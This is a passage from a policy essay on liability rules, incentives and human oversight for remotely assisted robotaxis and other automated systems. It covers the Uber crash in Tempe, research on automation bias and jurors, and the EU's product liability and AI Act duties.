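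x + p(x) × L

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. Under strict liability, a person who is indifferent to risk and whose assets, y, are smaller than L will minimise x + p(x) × y instead, and so will spend too little on safety. Somebody with very few assets will take no care at all.

Negligence rules reduce this problem because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. In a hypothetical case, a small staffing firm with $500,000 in assets could cause an accident costing $1 million. A safer procedure costs $40,000 a year and cuts the annual probability of the accident from 10 to 4 percent, which prevents $60,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm would save only 6 percent of $500,000, or $30,000, so it would not adopt the procedure. Under negligence, the procedure would remove the firm's expected liability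 of $50,000, so the firm would adopt it. Negligence rules have this effect only if a court can tell whether the firm followed the procedure, and the best evidence may be a log that the firm controls.

Shavell also discusses a weakness of the British plan, which is that insurers have difficulty telling safe companies from dangerous ones. In his example, an insurer cannot tell how well a power company trains the operators of its nuclear plant. An insurer of a remote driving centre could easily confirm that every screen shows how old the picture is, but would struggle to judge how closely a tired assistant studies it. People with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If somebody with $30,000 insured a $100,000 risk, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have paid. This is a good argument for compulsory insurance, such as the cover Germany requires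 for the technical supervisor.

Vicarious liability deals with the problem differently, by making the employer pay. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) shows that a business can profit from its workers' inability to pay if they alone are liable. The gain is the unpaid part of a judgment multiplied by its probability. With a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 million judgment against a worker who has $30,000, the business avoids $9,700 of expected cost a year. Vicarious liability returns that cost to the business, which gives it a reason to train and supervise its staff better. Sykes set aside cases in which the employer supplied defective equipment, where the employer can be liable for its own negligence.

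The effect is strongest when the employer can see what its workers do. Sykes, drawing on work by the economist Bengt Holmstrom, explains that an employer who cannot observe care can only reward or punish results. Punishing results is a weak deterrent because serious accidents are so rare that most careless workers will never cause one, and a larger penalty does not deter a worker who already faces bankruptcy. An employer who can easily observe care needs only a small but certain penalty. Remote centres are unusually easy to observe. Waymo logs what its agents do and withdraws certification after a mistake, so it hardly needs the threat of a ruinous lawsuit. Sykes also cites evidence that employers very rarely use their right to recover damages from employees, and suggests that liability has little effect on momentary carelessness.

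A business can undo much of this by hiring an independent contractor with few assets. Sykes's analysis applies to contractors as well as employees, which supports basing liability on who controls the work rather than who formally employs the worker.

There is still a case for some personal penalties. In a 1993 article, Polinsky and Shavell argue that state fines can make employees more careful if the fines exceed any financial penalty the firm could impose. Employees would demand higher pay for taking that risk, so the firm would indirectly bear the fines. Its own liability should therefore be the harm minus the employee's fine. If an accident caused $100,000 of harm and the employee paid a $5,000 fine, the firm would owe $95,000. This could justify fining an assistant who answers without looking, but it would not reduce delays in the video the assistant receives.

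### A company considers better screens

In an invented example, a robotaxi company's remote staff advise its cars using small screens, and each person serves many cars. Better screens and more staff would cost $0.4 million a year and cut expected harm from $1.0 million to $0.3 million. The new equipment would also let staff control a car directly. After its cost, the upgrade would save society $0.3 million a year. The company's decision depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for.

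| Liability rule | Company's annual cost without the upgrade | Company's annual cost with the upgrade | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays for all harm | $1.0m | $0.4m + $0.3m = $0.7m | Upgrade |
| Victims recover half while staff "advise" but everything once they "control" | $0.5m | $0.4m + $0.3m = $0.7m | No upgrade |
| Only the worker is liable | $0 | $0.4m | No upgrade |

Under the middle rule, running a safer service would cost the company an extra $0.2 million a year. Damages for bad advice are halved to account for victims who cannot afford to prove a software defect or cannot show that an assistant's answer caused the crash. No legislature has enacted such a reduction. A jury will find it easier to blame someone who steered the vehicle than someone who gave advice.

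Part of the problem is that paying half of victims' losses is too little to make the company upgrade. If victims recovered the same share whatever the staff did, the company would upgrade once that share passed about 57 percent, which is the $0.4 million cost divided by the $0.7 million of harm prevented. But if taking control brings full liability, the share for advice must exceed 70 percent. At 60 percent, the company's total cost without the upgrade is $0.60 million. With the upgrade, it is $0.58 million if control makes no legal difference and $0.70 million if control brings full liability, so the company would upgrade only in the first case.

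A legal line between advising and controlling distorts a company's decision about what operators can see and control only if crossing it changes what the company pays. In Germany it changes little, because the keeper is strictly liable either way. In Britain, robotaxi companies currently have an incentive to let remote drivers steer, because the insurer pays without proof of fault only while the car drives itself. California avoids part of the problem by requiring that every remote assistant be able to stop the car, so a company cannot reduce its liability by leaving out the stop button.

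If only workers were liable, they might demand higher wages to make up for the risk. But workers with little to lose would probably not demand enough to make the upgrade worthwhile.

The example leaves out permits, recalls and reputation, which can matter more than damages. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* (2026), an article in a transport newsletter, puts Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian it dragged at $8 million to $12 million. General Motors had already lost more than $10 billion on Cruise. The article attributes the company's collapse to its lack of candour with the California DMV.

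### Watching, recording and hurrying

The same reasoning applies to monitoring. Suppose a company considers having assistants watch each car for 20 seconds after they answer a safety question. In Austin, this might have given the agent another chance to notice the stop arms. But a worker who watches in order to intervene can be at fault for missing something, and the Law Commission would count that worker as a driver. If the company pays for all harm regardless of fault, the extra duty does not add to its liability, and it should pay for the watching whenever that prevents more harm than it costs in wages. If the company pays only when somebody was at fault, its lawyers may prefer not to have assistants watch, because the duty creates another way for the company to be liable.

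Claimants can use the logs that engineers keep for finding faults as evidence in court. A company that is liable only for fault can therefore expect to pay more compensation if its logs are complete when its staff or software performs badly. A vehicle keeper in Germany has less reason to leave gaps in the logs, because it must normally compensate the victim whatever they show.

A Florida case shows how valuable such records can be. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's driver-assistance system went through a stop sign and hit two people, killing Naibel Benavides and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash, according to written evidence to a US Senate committee from Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina (Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*). After an independent expert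 recovered the data from the car, Tesla acknowledged that it also had them on its servers. The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla, according to Changing Lanes. Tesla owed about $42.5 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The case did not involve a remote operator, but remote centres also keep crucial evidence on company servers.

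Targets for handling time can reduce care more directly. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains that when a job has several parts, rewarding the part that is easy to measure draws attention away from the rest. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality. A remote centre can time every answer, but a correct "No" may not show whether the operator looked carefully or guessed.

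Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company handles a million safety questions a year, and that spending five more seconds on each would prevent $60,000 of expected harm a year. The extra time is about 1,389 hours, or $41,700 at $30 an hour. A company that pays for all the harm should allow the extra time. A company that pays for half would save only $30,000, so it would lose money by allowing it. Some time limit is still reasonable, because a car waiting in traffic is also a hazard.

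Two remedies follow from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. An employer can pay a fixed wage with no bonus for speed, or it can put easily measured tasks and other tasks in separate jobs. A robotaxi company could set time targets for staff who check whether a cabin is clean, but not for those who decide whether a car may pass a school bus. Waymo already certifies agents for particular types of question, so it could probably separate the jobs this way without much reorganisation. Waymo also measures correctness as well as handling time, so the time measure alone does not show that the company puts speed before care.

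### Undisclosed evidence under EU law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), reduces what companies can gain by withholding evidence. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. In October, Germany's parliament passed a law modernising its product liability rules, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

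The directive would help the hypothetical pedestrian whom a robotaxi hit at dusk after its assistant saw a delayed picture. She would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The developer would then have to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court could protect trade secrets, but it could also make the developer present technical data in an understandable form. If the developer failed to disclose the evidence, the court would presume the product was defective.

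The developer could try to rebut that presumption, and the pedestrian would still have to prove her injury and its cause. But the directive requires the court to presume a causal link if the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect. If the case remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, perhaps because the software is complex, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how an AI system works to qualify for this lower standard of proof, according to the preamble published by the Council of the EU (2024).

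A company has to disclose only the evidence it has, which leaves a gap when nobody recorded any. The preamble partly closes this gap by applying the presumption of a defect to products that lack legally required logging equipment. But a German keeper that never stored the picture the technical supervisor saw could not disclose it and might not have broken any logging rule. Lawmakers who want courts to see that picture need to require companies to store it.

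Several other provisions would help victims of remotely assisted vehicles:

- A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a robotaxi firm could not avoid liability by arguing that it sells only rides, as Waymo might in Texas.
- A mistake by a third party, such as a staffing firm's assistant, does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim.
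- A manufacturer cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract.
- Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration by people operating machinery, according to the preamble. A workstation that is safe only if its user never loses concentration could therefore be defective.

The Product Liability Directive covers defective products but not careless people. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation, while a centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was enough. The AI Act regulates companies and does not compensate victims, so it cannot replace liability rules. Still, a new law would add less for robotaxi victims than the debate suggests,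 because the Product Liability Directive already covers software. It would help most with claims that a remote worker or operating company was careless, where disclosure still depends on national rules.

### Documented conduct and inferred motives

The hypothetical company had a financial reason to keep its staff on small screens, but that does not show that any real company has limited its staff's information or control to save money on lawsuits. Critics find the behavior of several companies suspicious, but there are other possible explanations.

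| Documented conduct | Motive that critics might infer | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo calls its remote staff assistants and says they do not drive | To avoid negligence claims | The work fits SAE's definition, and the car can keep driving if the link fails |
| Seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their vehicles need help | To hide how much they depend on people | Competitors could use the figures |
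| Tesla redacts its descriptions of robotaxi crashes | To conceal its mistakes | It considers the descriptions confidential business information |
| Tesla denied having key data about the Benavides crash | To weaken the victims' case | Poor record-keeping |

Koopman mostly infers why developers prefer product liability claims. In his trolley example, the managers rename the remote operator because they think full autonomy will attract investors. He offers no internal documents showing that a real company did this, and he says the example does not exactly describe any particular company. Tesla's use of remote driving is some evidence against his theory, because remote driving exposes the company to simpler negligence claims.

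Companies' promises to accept liability also need checking. Mercedes-Benz executives said in 2022 that the company would accept legal responsibility for what a car did under its Drive Pilot system. The newsletter Changing Lanes later reported that the American subscription terms keep the driver responsible as a fallback, limit the company's liability and require arbitration. The newsletter also says that Waymo has avoided a verdict like the one against Tesla because it accepts liability in advance, but Waymo may have had fewer serious crashes or settled its claims.

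### Proposals for dividing responsibility

Smith would treat the company that develops and deploys an automated vehicle as its driver. The company acts through "machine agents", such as the driving software, and "human agents", such as remote assistants. If a Waymo hit a child beside a school bus, her family would not need to prove whether the software or the remote assistant had made the mistake. The company would gain nothing by calling its remote assistants advisers. A court would still have to decide what careful driving means for a combination of software and people, but that is easier than examining each separately.

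Smith's approach also makes it easier to hold a company responsible for poor planning. A year before San Francisco's power cut, a federal advisory committee warned that automated vehicles might fail at junctions with dead traffic lights, and that a power cut could slow their communication with human advisers. An individual assistant could have done nothing about that warning, but Waymo could have planned for it. Smith says that remote staff who help emergency services need authority, situational awareness, training and the technical means to act. These closely match the conditions of meaningful oversight, except that Smith does not mention time.

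He also objects to contracts that force customers into arbitration. The victims in the Benavides case could sue only because they were not Tesla customers. A robotaxi passenger injured in the same crash as a pedestrian might therefore have to accept private arbitration, while the pedestrian could go before a jury.

William Widen, a law professor, and Koopman have proposed rules for vehicles in which a person and a computer share the driving. The rules distinguish between a computer driving alone and one driving under human supervision, and they give a person time to take over before that person becomes responsible. They were written mainly for people in the driver's seat, but the grace period would also suit remote driving. If it lasted ten seconds, a company could not shift the blame to a remote driver by handing over control two seconds before a crash. The rule would require accurate logs,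 because the outcome of a dispute could depend on when the handover began.

The law and economics scholars Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi propose "manufacturer residual liability". Operators would remain liable for their own negligence, and the manufacturer would pay for accidents that neither a careless operator nor a careless victim caused. This would help the pedestrian at the dusk crossing, because the remote assistant acted reasonably on a delayed picture. It would also give operators and manufacturers a reason to be careful.

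One weakness of the proposal is that a manufacturer that designs the operator's screen has little financial reason to make it prevent operators' careless mistakes. Suppose those mistakes account for $0.6 million of $1.0 million in annual harm. The manufacturer would pay only the other $0.4 million, so a clearer screen that prevented the mistakes would not reduce its liability. The operators' employer would have to demand the better screen. A large hospital might manage that, but a small staffing firm probably has to use whatever the robotaxi company provides. The problem largely disappears if one company makes the system and employs the operators, because that company also pays for the harm their mistakes cause.

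The newsletter Changing Lanes proposes that, as a condition of its permit, a company accept 100 percent of the liability for incidents that occur while its driving system is in control. The company could recover money from its suppliers later. The newsletter argues that regulators could use a company's willingness to accept this condition as an easy test of its confidence in its technology. No jurisdiction has formally adopted the idea. The condition should cover remote staff as well as software, or a company could argue that a remote driver was in control.

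### Could full liability make things worse?

A company that pays for every accident might remove its remote staff because they cost money and make mistakes. Removing them would be harmless only if they did not improve safety. In theory, a fully liable company should keep staff who cost $0.3 million a year and prevent $0.5 million of harm. But a small company that could not pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to keep staff who are useful mainly in rare emergencies. Some dangerous conduct also never leads to a claim. The Waymo in Austin injured nobody, so full liability would have cost the company nothing. Regulators therefore need the power to require human help even when liability gives companies little reason to provide it.

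Full liability could also slow the introduction of safer services. Changing Lanes reports that Waymo's advantage over human drivers in serious-injury crashes has since grown to 92 percent, so a delay could leave more people hurt. Suppose ordinary taxis cause $1.0 million of harm but pay for only $0.2 million, because many victims cannot prove fault. Robotaxis that cause $0.3 million of harm and pay for all of it would have a higher liability bill, even though they are safer.

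In a 2012 article discussed by Changing Lanes, Marchant and Lindor warned that strict manufacturer liability could make smaller companies uninsurable and protect established ones from competition. The newsletter replies that people made similar predictions in 1993 about technologies such as adaptive cruise control, which companies sold anyway. This comparison is weak, because a car with cruise control still has a human driver who is liable for most crashes. The newsletter's stronger argument is that insurers can price a predictable duty to pay more easily than an occasional nine-figure verdict. Lawmakers could also reduce the disadvantage to autonomous vehicle companies by applying strict liability to conventional vehicles. Germany already makes the keeper of an ordinary taxi strictly liable, so its robotaxi companies do not have to compete with taxi firms that pay only when a victim proves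 fault.

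## Whether blame makes people supervise machines better

A company can weigh the price of a better screen against the damages it expects to pay, but it is less clear that the threat of blame will keep a person alert through hours of watching a machine that rarely fails. The leading criminal case on this point concerns a woman who was in the driver's seat of an Uber test car, not operating it remotely, and who had a better view and better controls than most remote operators.

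### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was supervising a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact.

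| Time before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Approaches at about 45 miles per hour | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Calculates that a collision is imminent, and holds back its brakes so that the driver can take over | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | Still holding back | Looks up |
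| 0.02 seconds | | Starts to steer |

Vasquez's own phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip, and she was looking down for nearly a third of that time. Her lawyers later said she had been reading staff messages on her work phone and only listening to the programme. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her, and that her failure to watch the road and the driving system was the probable cause of the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

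The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

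When Uber's system could not prevent a crash, it relied on the driver to brake hard and reduce the impact. But the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop even with maximum braking, and the system recognised the emergency too late for that. Vasquez, the driver, could have prevented the crash only by spotting the danger before the system recognised it.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person so that it could run more cars, and gave the driver a tablet for recording events. Using the tablet sometimes meant looking away from the road.

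Uber already threatened its operators with dismissal for using a phone. Cameras recorded them as they drove, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anybody had checked Vasquez's recordings, although she had completed the test route 73 times. An operator who used a phone therefore risked a severe penalty but had little chance of being caught.

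After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. This system seems a much better way to keep a driver's eyes on the road than blame, because it works while the driver is still distracted.

### The decision to prosecute only the driver

The local prosecutor's office had once taken part in a safety campaign with Uber, so it sent the case to another county (Jones Day, 2019). The county attorney there, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her one-page letter, but she wrote that the video of the collision probably did not show the scene accurately and recommended expert analysis of what the driver should have been able to see. Polk may have spared Uber because prosecutors usually have to connect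 a company's crime to the conduct and state of mind of particular people, and several ordinary management decisions had combined to create this risk.

The case against Vasquez went back to the first county, where prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so the prosecution did not have to prove that Vasquez's inattention caused Herzberg's death. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes that the offence was a felony the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber had quickly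 settled with Herzberg's family.

Because Vasquez pleaded guilty and Uber settled, no jury decided how much the missing second operator or the disabled brakes should have counted in her favour.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complicated automated system fails, people sometimes blame the nearest human operator, who had limited control over it, and this protects the system's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

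One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error, and some mentioned the control room's poor design only near the end.

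Elish also describes a case in which the operators largely escaped blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. Its screen showed that no dose had been delivered, so the technicians could not have known otherwise. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, investigators had spent months establishing what went wrong.

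Elish's concept only partly fits Vasquez. She had an unobstructed view, a brake pedal, several weeks of training and enough time, which met all four conditions of meaningful oversight, but she failed because she was not paying attention. The concept better fits the Nogales pilot, whose second screen showed no engine data.

Uber avoided prosecution, but it is also hard to say that it kept its reputation. As Elish points out, Tempe's police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. Arizona's governor nevertheless suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and the NTSB criticised the company at length.

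Even so, Elish was right to be suspicious of the job itself. The NTSB considers humans "very poor" at watching automation for failures. It describes long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it seldom fails. Uber employed 254 people to do this work, so it should have expected some of them to stop watching. Vasquez was at fault, but her prosecution did not address Uber's part in making that kind of fault likely. Elish's term would be more useful if it also covered people who deserve some of the blame but receive nearly all of the punishment. Elish says she is describing public perceptions rather than legal liability, so the term does not determine how a court should divide responsibility.

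### Telling people that they will have to answer for it

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the habit of relying on a machine's cues instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the machine despite evidence against it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had eighty students perform a simplified flying task with 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had an automated aid that prompted them, and the experimenter told them that the aid was fallible but their gauges were always right. The aid failed to report six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges contradicted, and students followed an average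 of 3.92 of them.

These students stopped checking the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought it reported events correctly about 81 percent of the time, when the real figure was 94 percent. Over the whole session, though, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so removing the aid would have prevented the errors it caused but increased the total number of errors.

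Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability in a 2000 study. Students did a similar task with an automated aid, and some expected to have to justify their performance in an interview afterwards. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, but those who had to answer for speed or for how well they tracked a moving target did not improve in the same way. A remote centre that questions its staff mainly about handling time might therefore get none of the benefit.

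Another experiment with students had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters had made accountable.

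The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in a flight simulator and found that making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and less likely to make errors, but this may be because careful people are more inclined to feel accountable. Airline pilots also know they can lose their licences or their lives if they make mistakes, so an interview with a researcher probably adds little pressure.

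*Check the box!* (2023) tested something close to a legal warning. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. The experimenters told one group that they were responsible for the decision, told another that the system could make errors, and gave a control group only general information.

| Group | People | Average time on the most closely comparable detail page | Average clicks there |
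|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28 | 48 seconds | 12 |
| Told they were responsible | 32 | 55 seconds | 15 |
| Told about possible errors | 33 | 74 seconds | 22 |

These figures come from the first task, and individuals varied so much that the small difference between the control and responsibility groups means very little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that emphasising responsibility did not help. Telling people about the system's errors made them check more and feel more responsible, but it did not lead them to choose better applicants.

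Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out two limits of the earlier experiments: an experimenter was usually present, and most sessions were too short to show how long the effect of accountability lasts. Wilkins told 20 people that they would be interviewed after playing a computer game with an automated partner, and told another 20 that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources and got different scores. But they did not differ significantly in how ready they felt to justify their decisions, so it is unclear whether accountability caused these differences.

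Lerner (2003) reviews the wider research and concludes that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make judgement worse. An earlier review by Lerner and Tetlock, which Wilkins summarises, found that accountability helps most when people learn before deciding that they will be held accountable, and don't know what their audience wants to hear. Remote assistants often know what their managers want because the managers praise quick answers.

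Accountability can also interfere with learning. After a near miss, pilots who answer to supervisors appear less likely to think about how they could have reduced the danger. If a remote centre punishes every mistake its operators admit, they may report fewer mistakes.

Nobody in these experiments faced the threat of a lawsuit. The students all expected to explain their own decisions within an hour or so. A lawsuit follows only a tiny fraction of mistakes, often years later, and the employer usually pays. If the student experiments apply to remote work at all, they support a weekly review of recorded answers much more strongly than personal liability.

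### How observers divide the blame

Jurors judging a remote operator who failed to correct a machine may not divide the blame as a safety engineer would. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018; revised version published in 2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine.

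When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers concluded that juries may not put enough pressure on manufacturers to fix their software, and that national safety rules may be needed.

This is a reasonable concern in a case like Herzberg's, where the software and the supervisor both failed. But the experiment's participants read only a short story, without the weeks of expert evidence about disabled brakes that a jury would hear. The jury in the Benavides case put most of the fault on the Tesla's driver, which fits the experiment, but its punitive damages against Tesla do not look lenient. All the human drivers in the experiment were in the car. Participants might be kinder to a remote assistant who had only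 a camera feed, or harsher because the assistant was not in any danger.

### The temptation to agree with the machine

Doctors face a different problem when a computer records its own findings. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The experimenters kept the radiologist's mistake the same and varied what an AI system had found.

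AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, gives the figures for the 1,334 participants. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50.0 percent of jurors held the radiologist liable, compared with 72.9 percent when the AI had found it. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5 and 78.7 percent. Bernstein said that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI.

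Jurors have some reason to react this way, since a radiologist who ignores a correct warning has had an extra chance to get it right. But a warning is worth much less if the AI often raises false alarms. When the experimenters told jurors that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent. Courts should therefore let jurors hear a system's error rates along with its answer in the case.

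In a follow-up study published in 2026, the AI again found an abnormality that the radiologist missed, but the experimenters varied how many times the radiologist reviewed the scan. Nearly 75 percent of jurors found against a radiologist who had reviewed it once, with the AI's result available. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the figure fell to 53 percent if the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The second review changed nothing for the patient, but jurors evidently took it as a sign of care. This may encourage hospitals to pay for second reviews whether or not they find more disease. AJMC (2026) notes that researchers do not know whether a second review would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

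Baird, one of the researchers, told Radiology Business that radiologists have an incentive to go along with AI, since overruling it and being wrong would count against them. If half of a system's alarms are false, a radiologist who always agreed with it would send 50 of every 100 flagged patients for unnecessary tests, some of which, such as a lung biopsy, can injure people. A patient who sued over one of these tests would probably find it hard to persuade a jury that the radiologist should have ignored the warning.

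These experiments measured what jurors think, not whether radiologists defer more when they fear a lawsuit, although that is plausible. Fear of personal liability could also affect remote assistants, who might keep a car stopped whenever the picture was slightly unclear. This caution would have prevented the mistake in Austin, but it would also leave cars blocking junctions, where other vehicles might hit them or an ambulance might need to pass. A company that counts only wrong approvals will encourage such caution, so it should also count unnecessary refusals.

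### What nobody has tested on remote operators

Research on remote supervisors has mostly varied their workload and equipment. The study by Bogg and Birrell that California's legislators considered, for example, varied the number of vehicles but not how much blame the supervisors expected. No published experiment appears to vary both the liability of remote operators and the quality of their equipment.

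In a simple experiment, researchers could give 200 trained assistants the same recorded scenes, some containing a hidden danger. They could warn half of the assistants that they would have to justify every answer, and show half of each group the age of the picture. They could then count dangerous approvals and needless refusals, and time each answer. If the warning reduced dangerous approvals only among assistants who could see the age of the picture, that would be good evidence that blame improves supervision only when people have the means to do better.

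The threat of blame cannot make an operator react to an event that has not yet appeared on the screen, so it cannot compensate for latency. It might still help when an operator has a clear picture and plenty of time but does not bother to look.

### The duty to supervise under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes companies responsible for oversight instead of threatening the overseer with blame. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, normally its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret or disregard the output, and stop the system. Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible and still followed it, so awareness of automation bias will not be enough.

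Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. These two articles directly cover information, skill and authority. Neither specifies how much time an overseer needs, although oversight that comes too late is hardly effective.

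Whether these duties apply depends on the machine:

| Machine | How the Act treats it | Consequence for the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot with AI that performs a safety function, if an outside body must assess the device | High-risk, with Articles 14 and 26 applying in full | The maker must design for oversight, and the hospital must provide a capable overseer |
| Car or drone with similar AI | High-risk, but the Act leaves the detailed duties to vehicle and aviation law | Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly |

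The EU already had approval systems for vehicles and aircraft, and lawmakers did not want to impose a second set of requirements on the same products. When the European Commission writes new rules under those systems, it must take into account the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, but not Article 26. This leaves a significant gap for remote work, because vehicle approval focuses on the vehicle, while the competence and authority of remote assistants depend on the company that employs them. National laws such as Germany's have to fill that gap.

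In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to delay the duties for medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, as part of a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Commission has also proposed treating medical devices more like cars and drones, in which case neither article would apply directly to surgical robots.

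Oversight that starts out good may also get worse with practice. A commentary in Tech Policy Press describes research that associated AI systems giving direct answers with greater reliance over time. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to notice even obvious errors. A hospital that trained a surgeon once and never retested them might satisfy an inspector while its oversight weakened.

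### Should the law require a human at all?

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, thinks rules like these can do harm. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms used by governments, for example to assess criminal defendants. He argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse because an agency can justify using a flawed algorithm by pointing to the human who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

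Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that using the algorithm was appropriate and that its proposed oversight worked in practice. The public could then review this evidence before the agency adopted the system.

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree that adding a person often fails. *Humans in the Loop* (2023) criticises the assumption that a human and a machine together will combine the strengths of both. But they think a person can be useful if lawmakers decide what the person is for and regulate the whole arrangement accordingly. A human may be there to correct errors, keep a service running when the machine fails, explain decisions, slow a process down or take responsibility when something goes wrong. These jobs need different equipment and people.

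This approach explains much of what went wrong in Tempe. Uber needed its operator to correct errors, but it also made her record events, which took her eyes off the road. It did little to check whether she was correcting errors, and after the crash she became the person who took responsibility. If Uber had designed the job for correcting errors, it would have monitored her attention and kept the second operator.

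Green's argument is stronger where a company has no evidence that its oversight works. Government algorithms differ from robotaxis in that a judge who reads a risk score usually has more than two seconds, but his demand for proof applies just as well to a control room. A robotaxi company could insert recorded scenes with known answers into its assistants' ordinary work. It would need a lot of them. If an assistant answered 300 test questions without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, by a common statistical rule of thumb:

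3 ÷ 300 = 0.01

That would allow 10,000 wrong answers a year at a company that handles a million safety questions annually. Pooling the results of 100 assistants would give a much more precise average, though it could hide a few assistants who were bad at the job.

The two positions are compatible if the law applies them in order. Lawmakers would first require the company to define the human's task, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price recommend, and then require evidence that people can do it. If tests show that they can't, as with a surgeon who has a fraction of a second to stop a needle, the company should have to make the machine safe without relying on that person, or not use it.
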